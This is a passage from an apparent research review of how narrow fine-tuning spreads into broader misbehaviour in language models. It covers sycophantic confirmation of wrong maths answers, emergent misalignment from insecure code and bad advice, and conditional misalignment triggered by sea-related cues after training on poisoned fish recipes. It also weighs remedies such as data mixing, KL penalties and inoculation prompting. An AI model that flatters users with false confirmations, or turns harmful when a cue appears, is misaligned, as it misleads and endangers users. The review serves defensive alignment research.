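The comparison with mixing is weaker than it looks. A reader of the post asked why the gap was so large, since the two methods should act alike when the ordinary responses come from the reference model. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the responses had come from elsewhere, so mixing had taught the model the patterns of that dataset, while the KL penalty had kept it close to its earlier behaviour. They added that some of the responses were not very good. The dataset consists of preference pairs, and the preferred response in a pair is sometimes poor too.

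Such data put mixing at a disadvantage because mixing trains the model to copy each response, including its faults. The KL penalty uses the response only as context for comparing two models, and DPO needs only one response to be better than the other. The direction of the KL penalty may also have mattered. Azarbal and colleagues used KL(q‖p), which penalises a rare new behaviour more heavily than mixing does, even when the mixed responses come from the reference model.

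The choice of examples also affected how well mixing worked. The general dataset had only 221 unique examples, and a more diverse set of safety examples protected the model better. So the experiment shows that 300 mediocre answers from another source are a poor addition to a training set. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test should be repeated with answers sampled from the reference model, which would show whether mixing itself is the problem.

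### Maths problems in which the user is always right

The second experiment concerns sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. In some prompts the user just asks for the answer. In others the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The proposed answer is always correct in the training data.

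*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data and prints an example. A user thinks the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The assistant praises the user's reasoning and then confirms the answer with Euclid's method.

The data contain no prompt in which the user proposes a wrong answer, such as 16. That prompt would be near-scope, because it differs from the existing one only in that number but should get a correction instead of a confirmation. Without it, "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" fit the data equally well. Every example is accurate and helpful, so a developer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

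The broader rule, confirming every answer, is also easier to follow. In the printed example, the praise comes before the calculation, so a model that confirms only correct answers would have to solve the problem before writing its first word.

Fine-tuning produced the broader rule. The model became more likely to confirm wrong answers to GCD problems, other maths problems, and questions about capital cities and medicine. The increase was larger in maths than in the other two subjects. The researchers counted only cases in which the model gave the correct answer when asked plainly, so ignorance doesn't explain the increase. The same training also improved the model's maths, including on problems about remainders, which Euclid's method uses but the dataset never asks about directly. The developer would want to keep the improvement in maths while preventing the increase in confirming wrong answers.

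Wichers and colleagues found sycophancy after expanding the data to 1,000 examples, dropping the plain problems, and computing the loss only on the assistant's responses. The original training had also taught the model to predict the user's messages, so it might have learned to expect users who are always right. The later result shows that sycophancy doesn't depend on training on the user's messages. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also uses part of the dataset to study models that agree with wrong users.

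The only protective examples Azarbal and colleagues used were corrections of wrong claims about capital cities. The KL and hidden-state penalties were promising, and gradient projection gave the best combination of maths ability and resistance to users who were wrong. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the confidence intervals were wide with six training runs per method. Safe LoRA did poorly again. The researchers suspect that the difference between a base model and its chat version captures habits like refusing harmful requests, while sycophancy may even grow during chat training.

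Only corrections of wrong GCD answers kept the model from confirming wrong GCD answers; corrections from more distant subjects did not. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the *semantic distance* between the out-of-scope examples and the area to be protected helps predict success, though they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

The result has another possible explanation. A model can fit both the GCD problems and the capital-city corrections by checking claims about capitals and confirming everything in maths. More corrections about capitals would never contradict this odd rule, but a single corrected GCD answer does. The GCD corrections therefore supplied the missing negative example as well as being closer in subject, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. Corrections of wrong multiplication answers would test distance better, because they are close to GCD problems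 but would still let the model confirm every GCD answer.

Examples that correct a user also have to involve claims the model can judge. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that training against sycophancy worked best after the researchers removed claims whose truth the model didn't know. If the model can't tell whether the user is wrong, training it to correct the user teaches it to disagree without a reason.

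The model can supply the corrections itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a model's answer to a question asked without any user opinion as the target for the same question with a wrong suggestion added. The paper compares this with training on stored answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which can train a newer model toward outdated abilities and standards. For GCD problems, the method would produce the missing prompts and responses in the model's own style.

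Wichers and colleagues reduced sycophancy without any out-of-scope examples. They added a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts and left it out when testing. The sentence gives the model a reason to confirm the answer, and that reason is absent in ordinary use. Most such instructions worked, usually with a small loss of accuracy on GCD problems. But replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the sentence much less effective, and instructions to praise the user reduced the praise without reducing the agreement. The developer also has to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand, as does anyone writing corrections.

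### A toy model with seven kinds of trigger word

To study number and distance under simpler conditions, Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma an artificial rule. Each prompt contains a point in a square and a trigger word, and the correct answer is a colour. The triggers come from seven categories of 15 words each: objects, animals, positive emotions, negative emotions, actions, foods, and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". For real words, the answer is orange or green depending on where the point lies. Random strings follow a separate rule, with green and blue as the possible answers.

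The researchers then changed the rule for positive emotions only, making the answer blue for points in the upper half and orange for the rest. The other six categories were supposed to stay the same.

| Training data | Number of examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, 12 triggers from each category | 1,680 | 100% correct on new points and on held-out triggers |
| New rule, 9 positive-emotion triggers | 180 | New rule learned, 0% correct in every other category |
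| The same, plus 1 trigger from another category | 200 | Added trigger correct, little improvement elsewhere |
| The same, plus 5 triggers from one other category | 280 | Improvement in that category and sometimes in others |

The toy model's drop to 0% is a clear case of overgeneralization. The model most likely applied the new rule to every trigger, and nothing in the 180 examples showed that the trigger still mattered. Azarbal and colleagues describe the drop as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model had learned. But a model that had forgotten the old rule and guessed among three colours would be right about a third of the time, so one that got everything wrong must have been answering systematically.

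Adding one trigger with 20 data points mostly taught the model an exception for that trigger. If the trigger was "pizza", the model handled "pizza" correctly but still failed on other foods. A low out-of-scope loss would have hidden this failure, as with Model C in the invented emoji table.

Adding more triggers from the same category raised accuracy on the rest of that category. When the added triggers were objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy eventually also improved on categories absent from the added data, which Azarbal and colleagues call spillover. This suggests that the model had stopped memorising exceptions and begun to learn that the new rule applied only to positive emotions.

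The result is less encouraging as a share of the training set. Five triggers with 20 examples each make 100 examples, or 36% of the set, which exceeds the 25% limit the researchers set for their two main experiments. Each new trigger also added 20 examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Another run with 100 examples for a single trigger would separate them. Variety seems the more likely cause because 20 examples for "pizza" did so little for "burger". That would agree with the advice from Yunis and colleagues' experiments to add new kinds of request before adding more of the same kind.

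Random strings and negative emotions behaved differently from the other categories. A single random string restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Accuracy on negative emotions was the hardest to restore, improving only slowly with examples from that category, and those examples did little for other categories. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to how similar each category is to positive emotions, with random strings the least similar and negative emotions the most.

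The explanation is doubtful for random strings because they were also the only category with a separate rule in the original training, so the model had already learned to tell them from real words. One reminder may have been enough to reactivate that distinction, whereas the model had never needed to distinguish foods from emotions. Repeating the experiment with the same starting rule for all seven categories would show how much distance contributes.

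The result for negative emotions does not have that flaw, and it complicates the case for near-scope examples. In a version space, an example with "sad" would be the most informative, because it rules out "all emotions" and every broader rule. But negative-emotion examples were the hardest for Gemma to learn and helped the other categories least. Yunis and colleagues saw something similar when they taught a model to summarise only news. Examples of other kinds of summary could not replace examples of unrelated requests.

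In the GCD experiment, out-of-scope examples gave better protection when they were semantically close to the area they were meant to protect. In the toy experiment, areas were harder to protect when they were semantically close to the newly trained behaviour. Together, these results imply that the areas closest to the new behaviour need their own examples, and probably more of them, while a moderate number of examples from elsewhere may protect many areas farther from it. The toy model has only seven categories and an artificial task, and Azarbal and colleagues don't claim that it captures the full problem.

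### Fifty close examples or four thousand general ones

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of the number and closeness of examples on a larger scale. As with the GCD problems, all the training examples were good answers in their own setting. One set of 1,000 examples recommended keeping or sharing data where that is appropriate, for instance so that other scientists can repeat a study. After this training, four models with three to eight billion parameters were more likely to recommend the same for private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The share of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

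The researchers then mixed in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples. The misaligned answers remained common even when the safety examples outnumbered the original data by four to one, and adding more did not steadily improve the result. But about 50 good answers to privacy questions, less than 5% of the training set, returned the rate of misaligned answers to its level before fine-tuning.

Both kinds of added answer came from outside sources, so on-policy completions can't explain the difference. The 50 privacy answers still worked, so plain mixing can work with another model's responses if the prompts are close enough to the problem.

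But the 50 examples resembled the test questions in structure as well as subject. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each privacy question alongside a training example with a similar structure, then split the privacy questions at random into training and test sets. The general safety examples shared neither the subject nor this structure. Rephrasing the test questions lowered the rate of misaligned answers, though it stayed well above the original level, so wording matters somewhat. The experiment doesn't show whether 50 privacy questions in a completely different style would have worked as well.

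Bakman and colleagues also define distance more exactly, by comparing the original model's activations at the last token of each prompt. The privacy questions were almost as similar to the training prompts as the training prompts were to one another, and fine-tuning shifted both groups in similar directions. When the researchers made the two groups less similar during training, misalignment fell in most cases, which suggests that the similarity is part of the cause. With this change, the average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32 instead of 0.94, so the models learned somewhat less of the task.

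Both remedies assume that the developer knows privacy is at risk. Standard tests would be unlikely to reveal this risk, because the models trained on data sharing gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight general questions used in research on emergent misalignment. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the damage was so broad that examples from many subjects could be relevant to it.

General examples can also appear to work when they don't. *ContextLift* (October 2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmful data and found that general aligned examples reduced misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. Adding one sentence to the test prompt that hinted at the training domain raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. The general examples had apparently taught the models to behave well when nothing in the prompt was related to the harmful data.

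*ContextLift* addresses this by putting a sentence that describes a situation before the request in each aligned example. Including such a sentence mattered more than its subject, although matching the subject to the harmful data helped further. An example can therefore be close to the protected area in form as well as in topic. Some of the remaining misalignment occurred on prompts where the hint implied a request within the training domain, so those answers may partly be the trained behaviour appearing where it was intended.

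Examples can also be close in the kind of task they involve. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment follows the task more than the subject. Models trained on bad tutoring behaved badly as tutors in many subjects. On that basis, capital-city corrections should have protected behaviour on GCD problems, since both involve checking a user's claim, but they did not. The two results may differ because protection need not spread in the same way as misbehaviour.

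For refusals of harmful requests, distance seems to matter much less. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a form of gradient projection that uses a single safety example to compute the direction to protect. General harmful prompts preserved refusals almost equally well across all the attack categories tested. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that synthetic safety examples were enough to retain safety when they made up 10% of the training data and difficult cases were deliberately over-represented.

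A chat model has usually learned to refuse requests on many subjects before fine-tuning begins, so an example from any of them may preserve refusal on all of them. Declining to confirm a wrong GCD answer, however, depends on the particular calculation, and the model may have no comparable general behaviour to preserve. Even for refusals, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety examples didn't always make a model safer, and that too many led it to refuse harmless requests.

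## Choosing which out-of-scope examples to add

Fifty answers about privacy protected a model when thousands of general safety examples did not, but the researchers knew that privacy was at risk. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service usually doesn't know what is at risk, and it can't write matching out-of-scope examples for every dataset its customers upload. It could instead keep one general collection of good answers and mix some into each training run. Kaczér and colleagues tested how many answers this takes, and whether choosing them carefully works better than drawing them at random.

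### Four harmful datasets and four tests

The harmful datasets contain insecure Python code and bad advice on law, medicine and security. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the advice, and the datasets' creators removed obviously harmful answers. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 5,400 examples from one dataset at a time, and kept the rest for testing. They added answers to harmless requests from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic public collection, in amounts equal to 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the harmful data, or roughly 54 to 2,700 examples.

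A good method had to pass four tests:

- The model gives no misaligned answers to general questions. The test used eight open-ended questions in three formats each.
- It still gives harmful answers to 30 held-out questions from the training domain.
- It still learns harmless tasks, such as maths problems, when a customer trains it on those instead.
- Its answers are coherent.

GPT-4o-mini scored each answer out of 100 for alignment and coherence. Answers that scored below 50 for coherence counted as incoherent, and those that scored above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. An incoherent answer therefore can't count as misaligned, so a method that made the model incoherent would appear to reduce misalignment. The rule may also understate the narrow behaviour. After training on bad security advice, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to only 17% of security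 questions, but another 44% of its answers were incoherent.

### Scoring the candidates

The selection rule adapts a method that Moore and Lewis proposed in 2010 for choosing language-model training text. It compares how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predict the same good answer. Let A be the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, and M the same loss averaged over the misaligned models. The score is

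(M − A) / (A + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant. The score is high when the misaligned models find the answer much harder to predict than the aligned model does. Training on that answer should then oppose the changes that made those models misaligned. Averaging over several misaligned models reduces the influence of any one domain, since a model trained on code might simply have become worse at predicting prose.

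Suppose ε is 0.1 and two candidates have the following invented losses. The first candidate advises a user who has broken a friend's camera to admit it. The aligned model's loss, A, is 0.80 and three misaligned models have losses of 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40, so M is 1.30 and the score is 0.50/0.90 = 0.56. The second candidate answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A is 0.02 and M is 0.05, so the score is 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. Without ε, the scores would be 0.63 and 1.50, and "Paris" would rank first even though the misaligned models predict it almost perfectly.

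Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often comply with requests that aligned models decline. Adding these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped every answer with a word like "sorry", "apologize" or "cannot" among its first ten words, a filter they consider crude.

They estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with four models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. The company would also have to train the misaligned models once. None of these models had been trained on the dataset under test, because the test was meant to imitate a customer whose data the company has never seen.

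### How many random examples a selected one replaces

Without added examples, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to 18.8% of the general questions and incoherent answers to 18.1%, averaged over the four datasets. For the larger model, the figures were 30.3% and 7.7%. The table gives the same averages after each addition, calculated from the published results, with the incoherent share in brackets. "Selected" examples were chosen with the refusal filter. The on-policy examples pair randomly drawn WildGuardMix prompts with new answers from the original model.

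| Added | 7B, random | 7B, selected | 7B, on-policy | 32B, random | 32B, selected | 32B, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% (12.1%) | 9.6% (11.9%) | 10.7% (10.2%) | 20.9% (7.7%) | 21.8% (9.2%) | 16.4% (4.6%) |
| 5% | 2.2% (18.5%) | 1.0% (13.4%) | 2.4% (12.9%) | 5.2% (7.4%) | 4.5% (7.7%) | 5.1% (1.8%) |
| 20% | 1.2% (29.6%) | 0.5% (12.8%) | 1.9% (14.5%) | 1.6% (7.2%) | 0.8% (8.2%) | 0.9% (0.4%) |
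| 50% | 0.4% (26.4%) | 0.2% (13.4%) | 0.5% (13.3%) | 1.0% (7.1%) | 0.3% (9.0%) | 0.5% (0.0%) |

On the smaller model, 270 selected examples reduced misalignment slightly more than 1,080 random ones. On the larger model, 270 selected examples did barely better than 270 random ones, but 1,080 selected examples did better than 2,700 random ones. With only 54 examples, selection made little difference on either model. A selected example was therefore as effective as about four random ones at best, and sometimes no more effective than one.

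These ratios are rough because each figure comes from one training run per dataset. In the medical runs on the smaller model, raising the on-policy examples from 5% to 20% changed misalignment from 4.5% to 4.9%, so differences of half a point probably mean little.

The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen. Raising their share from 1% to 5% cut misalignment by at least two thirds in every column, while selecting examples at a fixed share cut it by at most about 60% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger one. None of the additions weakened the narrow behaviour much. With 5% selected examples, the smaller model gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the questions from its training domain, compared with 35.7% without them. The larger model's rate fell from 44.4% to 40.7%.

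The success of random examples conflicts with the earlier finding that good advice on other subjects failed to confine the effects of bad medical advice to medicine, even when it made up five sixths of the data. Here, adding general examples equal to half the medical data cut the larger model's misaligned answers from 35.4% to 1.3%. The two teams used different models, medical datasets and added examples. WildGuardMix's wide range of everyday requests may be closer to the open-ended test questions than advice on finance or sport is. The result at least shows that plain mixing can work, but the tests leave out prompts near the training domain, such as questions about diet for the medical models. *ContextLift* found that general examples can leave misalignment on such prompts.

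The on-policy results show that much of the incoherence came from training on answers the model had not written itself. Both sets of prompts were drawn at random from the same collection, but at 20%, the smaller model gave incoherent answers 29.6% of the time with the random WildGuardMix answers and only 14.5% of the time with its own. On the larger model, on-policy answers nearly eliminated incoherence. Selection may have helped the smaller model for a similar reason, since dividing by A favours answers to which the aligned model already assigns a high probability. But selection did not make the larger model more coherent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Kaczér and colleagues did not apply the selection rule to on-policy answers, which might combine the advantages of both.

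Their main results for the smaller model appear to compare 20% on-policy examples with 5% for the other methods, which favours the on-policy answers. The table above compares the methods at equal shares.

### Refusals as protective examples

The refusal filter mattered most on the larger model. With 5% added data, selection without the filter left 11.3% of general answers misaligned, more than twice the rate with random examples. Refusals sharply distinguish aligned from misaligned models, so they score well, but they give the model no practice at answering ordinary questions sensibly.

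Refusals are useful when the behaviour to protect is refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* favours safety examples that reinforce refusing. After fine-tuning with 150 added examples, harmful requests succeeded 20.4% of the time with this selection method and 27.4% with random selection. With 500, the rates were 7.8% and 8.7%, so most of the advantage disappeared. *Pharmacist* (2025) trains a separate model to rank safety data and reports harmfulness scores 3.54% lower on average than with random selection. Both gains are small compared with the effect of adding more data.

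### A penalty on the harmful answers themselves

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that carefully selected examples are currently the best defence, and that a KL penalty suppresses too much of the narrow behaviour. At their chosen weight of 0.1, the penalty cut the smaller model's misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.6%, with almost no incoherent answers. But it also cut the narrow behaviour, harmful answers within the training domain, from 35.7% to 19.2%.

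They computed this penalty on the harmful training data, as in their algebra experiment, so it directly opposed the behaviour being taught. For the medical dataset and the smaller model, changing the weight gave these results:

| KL weight | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
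| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Broad misalignment fell before the narrow behaviour did, so even a badly placed penalty was somewhat selective. For insecure code, a weight of 0.03 reduced misaligned general answers from 4.0% to 0.5% and kept nearly all the insecure coding. No weight worked as well for medicine, but in earlier experiments a KL penalty on other subjects had confined bad advice to medicine without weakening it.

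The comparison gives no reason to prefer added examples to KL penalties in general, because only the added-example runs used out-of-scope prompts, and they used hundreds. Applying the penalty to the same 270 WildGuardMix prompts would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the prompts. A provider may still prefer the penalty as tested because it needs no extra data.

The penalty also slowed the learning of harmless tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct answers. Without a penalty, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school maths problems. With penalty weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, its final accuracy was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%. Alternating the reinforcement learning with batches of ordinary WildGuardMix examples did not reduce accuracy, which was 91.3% with 5% added.

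### Penalising one direction of change

A September 2026 study measured a similar cost in a different setting. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, gave a teacher model a malicious system prompt and had it write number sequences. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the sequences without that prompt. Nothing in the numbers looked harmful, but the student gave misaligned answers to 29.6% of open-ended questions. A KL penalty reduced this at a growing cost to its accuracy on the number task:

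| Method | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The corridor penalty targets only changes related to the unwanted trait. Before training, Liu and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to the original model, each with safe and malicious candidate answers. They recorded how a malicious system prompt changed the probabilities of those answers, and condensed the pattern into a single weighted sum. During training, they recalculated this sum every five steps. If d is its change since the start and τ the allowed change in either direction, the extra loss is

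λ [max(0, d − τ)² + max(0, −τ − d)²]

The extra loss is zero between −τ and τ, so the model can learn the number task freely as long as it doesn't become much more or less likely to give the malicious answers.

The advantage in accuracy is large, but the misalignment rates are uncertain. Each model answered eight questions 20 times, and the corridor's rate had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three training runs. Its true rate could easily be no better than that of KL at weight 2 or no worse than that of KL at weight 5. The loss of accuracy also wasn't always negligible. When Liu and colleagues used the method to stop a Llama model from acquiring a preference for particular animals, accuracy on the number task fell by about four points.

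A control experiment raises doubts about how specific the method is. In a student that would otherwise come to prefer owls, a corridor built from shuffled animal labels reduced the preference from 15.4% to 2.6%, almost as much as the correct corridor, which reduced it to 2.0%. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a corridor defined in advance might fail to contain unknown traits or might fail under longer training.

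*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the ordinary KL penalty but lets its weight decay during training, which could leave the model freer to learn the task later. But in the medical experiments, narrow models became broadly misaligned again once the penalty was gone, so a decaying weight would need testing well after it becomes small.

### Steering and inoculation

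Two methods in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison use no boundary examples. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues had used against sycophancy, was tested here by training the model under the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." Steering cut the smaller model's broad misalignment to 0.8%, but it also reduced the larger model's harmful medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2% and ruined the reinforcement learning on maths. Inoculation left broad misalignment at 11.5% on the smaller model and 4.5% on the larger one, where it also weakened the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise finds that inoculation prompting lowers misalignment both inside and outside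 the training domain, which is useful if the narrow behaviour is unwanted but not if the aim is to confine it. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculated models can also become misaligned again when a prompt resembles the training instruction.

### Behaviours without a ready-made misaligned model

The selection rule requires models that already show the failure. This requirement is easy to meet for emergent misalignment, because several public datasets produce it and the resulting models fail in similar ways. Kaczér and colleagues used models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice to choose the examples for the code experiments, and the examples still worked. This is weak evidence that the choice transfers between domains, since insecure code caused only 4.0% misalignment without added data. With 5% added data, random examples reduced misalignment to 0.6% and selected ones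 to 0.3%.

No public model overgeneralizes the emoji rule, but the developer can easily make one by fine-tuning on the thousand emoji-free emails alone. A birthday message full of emojis should have a higher loss under this model than under the original, and so a high score. The method would require one extra training run, and nobody has tested it on this kind of behaviour.

Averaging the loss over the whole answer could hide the difference. Suppose the narrow training lowers the probability of one emoji from 0.5 to 0.01 and changes nothing else in a 100-token message. The loss on that token rises by ln 50, or 3.9 nats, but the average rises by only 0.039. If the original loss is 0.80 and ε is 0.1, the score is 0.04, far below the 0.56 for the advice about the camera. A slight change in the model's general style could easily outweigh it. Scoring only the tokens with the largest differences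 might work better for behaviours that appear in only a few words.

The developer would also have to keep in-scope prompts out of the candidate pool. An emoji-filled email to the boss would score very well because the overgeneralizing model has learned to avoid writing one, but adding it would train the model to break the rule. Selection also can't supply a kind of prompt that the pool doesn't contain, such as emails to colleagues.

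A system prompt might replace the specially trained model. Liu and colleagues score each number sequence by how much more likely a malicious system prompt makes it, compared with neutral prompts. Training their Qwen model on the highest-scoring sixth of the data produced 36.4% misaligned answers, while training on the lowest-scoring sixth produced none. For Llama, the scores separated the results poorly. A developer could reverse the comparison and look for good answers that become less likely under the instruction "Never use emojis". This would require no extra training, but the developer would have to describe in advance how the behaviour is likely to spread.

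Another option is to choose examples by their subject. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes, which can also cause broad misalignment. They mixed in either ordinary instruction data or answers to questions about the model itself, in shares from 1% to 33%. The answers about the model protected it better than either the instruction data or inoculation prompting. The result covers one model and one dataset. The choice of subject rests on the theory that emergent misalignment disrupts the model's sense of its own character, which doesn't help in choosing examples for an emoji rule or an unwanted tool call.

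If a developer has no model that shows the failure and no theory of its cause, random prompts with on-policy answers are a reasonable starting point. On the larger Qwen model, 1,080 of these examples did about as well as 1,080 selected ones, and the trained model's answers were far more coherent.

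## Poisoned fish recipes and harmless other recipes

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, adding a few hundred general examples nearly eliminated misaligned answers to general questions, but those questions had little in common with the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Jan Dubiński, Jan Betley and three colleagues tested questions that did have something in common with the training data. Models that behaved well on the standard questions sometimes misbehaved when the same questions mentioned, for instance, a fishing trip. The team uses the term *conditional misalignment* for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data.

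A narrow behaviour is always conditional. The emoji rule, for example, should depend on the recipient. The developer needs to know which condition the model has learned and what it does when that condition holds.

### Six thousand recipes

The team's first experiment is close to a pure test of near-scope examples. All the training data are recipes, and a recipe is poisonous if and only if the dish contains fish or seafood. A language model listed 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 others, and for each dish wrote a user's request, a safe recipe, and a recipe with one clearly dangerous ingredient or step. The researchers kept the dangerous version for the fish and seafood dishes and the safe version for the rest. For example, the recipe for baked cod with garlic and herbs includes crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic, while the recipe for Filipino pork adobo is normal.

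They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one pass on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned fish recipes and the rest were harmless.

The harmless recipes are not strictly contrastive pairs, because pork adobo, for example, differs from baked cod in more than the fish. The instructions for listing the harmless dishes also excluded seaweed and any dish that normally relies on fish sauce or anchovy paste, so the training data contain few cases right at the boundary.

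A bigger gap is that every prompt asks for a recipe. The harmless recipes contradict the rules "poison every recipe" and "always do harm", but not "do harm whenever fish comes up" or "do harm whenever the sea comes up", which fit the data as well as the intended rule. Ruling out these broader rules would require harmless answers to prompts that mention fish but don't ask for a recipe.

### Ordinary and sea-related questions

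The test used the usual eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary and a sea-related version. These are the published rates of misaligned answers to three of them for GPT-4o, trained with 20% poisoned recipes:

| Ordinary version | Sea-related version | Ordinary | Sea-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | The same, in the maritime industry | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | The same, for a seafood dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
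| Feeling bored on a road trip | Feeling bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |

Another GPT-4o model judged the answers, using the same thresholds for alignment and coherence as Kaczér and colleagues. The researchers also removed any answer that contained a recipe or dwelt on food when the question hadn't asked for that. The misaligned answers in the table are therefore harmful in some way other than offering a poisoned dish.

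These rates are low and imprecise. Each model answered each question 100 times before exclusions, so 1.4% is about one answer per model. The general pattern is more reliable than any single figure. In both models and at all three shares of poisoned recipes, the sea-related versions produced more misalignment on average, and the rate rose with the share. The GPT-4o model in the table also scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA, where broadly misaligned models do worse.

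The main text of *Conditional misalignment* says that the models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share. The appendix contradicts this for GPT-4.1, which gave some at 10% and more at 30%. For that model, the harmless recipes didn't fully prevent misaligned answers even to questions unrelated to the sea.

### New situations and new conduct

The behaviour seems to have spread to new situations, from fish recipes to fishing trips, and to new conduct, from poisoned recipes to other kinds of harm. A model trained on the emoji rule would show the first kind of spread if it dropped emojis from birthday cards, and the second if it became rude only in emails to the boss.

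Dubiński and colleagues do point out that conditional misalignment isn't narrow, because once the cue is present the model can misbehave on many subjects. But they didn't measure the two kinds of spread separately, so the distinction is a reading of their data. For GPT-4o at the 20% share, the published results cover only part of what a full comparison would need:

| Prompt | Poisoned recipe | Other harmful answer |
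|---|---|---|
| New fish dish | Intended, but no figure | No figure |
| New dish without fish | No figure | No figure |
| Sea-related question | Outside the score | 1.4% to 8.7% on the three questions above |
| Ordinary question | Outside the score | 0% |

On this reading, the harmless recipes only partly limited the spread to new situations. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but not questions about fishing and the maritime industry. The maritime question mentions neither fish nor food, so the condition that triggered misaligned answers was apparently broader than fish. The harmless recipes also didn't prevent new kinds of misaligned behaviour, since the misaligned answers to sea-related questions weren't recipes.

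Neither failure is surprising, because no training example showed the model behaving well when a user mentioned fish. A friendly answer to someone bored on a fishing trip would have been evidence against both kinds of spread. To limit only the spread to new conduct, a developer could use a conversation in which the user gets a poisoned cod recipe and then asks how to earn money, and the model gives sound advice. The full cue would still be present in that conversation, but the harm would be restricted to the recipe.

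The paper reports no test on new recipes, so it isn't clear how well the models learned the intended behaviour. If they seldom poisoned new fish dishes, the low rates on sea-related questions could partly reflect weak learning, as with Model B in the invented emoji table. Every mixture was also at least 70% harmless, so we don't know how much worse the spread would have been with fewer harmless recipes.

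Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its training loss by becoming generally more harmful, or by becoming more harmful when certain features are present, such as fish or code. Harmless examples counteract the general change, because a generally harmful model would predict them badly. They do much less to counteract a change tied to features they lack.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

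In the second experiment, the harmful and harmless data had almost nothing in common. The harmful data was the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment. For the harmless data, the researchers took ordinary users' requests from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4.1 answer them. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100% and trained three models for each mixture.

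They asked the eight standard questions with no system prompt, then with one that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The template says nothing about security or harm, and merely makes the answer look like the training data. These are the rates of misaligned answers, averaged over the eight questions:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, mixtures with up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
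| Python template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, mixing in one ordinary chat answer for every nine pieces of insecure code kept GPT-4o's misalignment rate below 0.4%. Dilution had much less effect with the template. Raising the share of ordinary chat from 10% to 80% lowered the rate by about a tenth in GPT-4o and by just over a quarter in GPT-4.1, and some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

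Results on individual questions can differ from the averages. When asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o was most often misaligned at an intermediate share of insecure code, and a larger share lowered the rate. To check this, the researchers trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap. A developer therefore can't assume that more harmless data will improve every answer.

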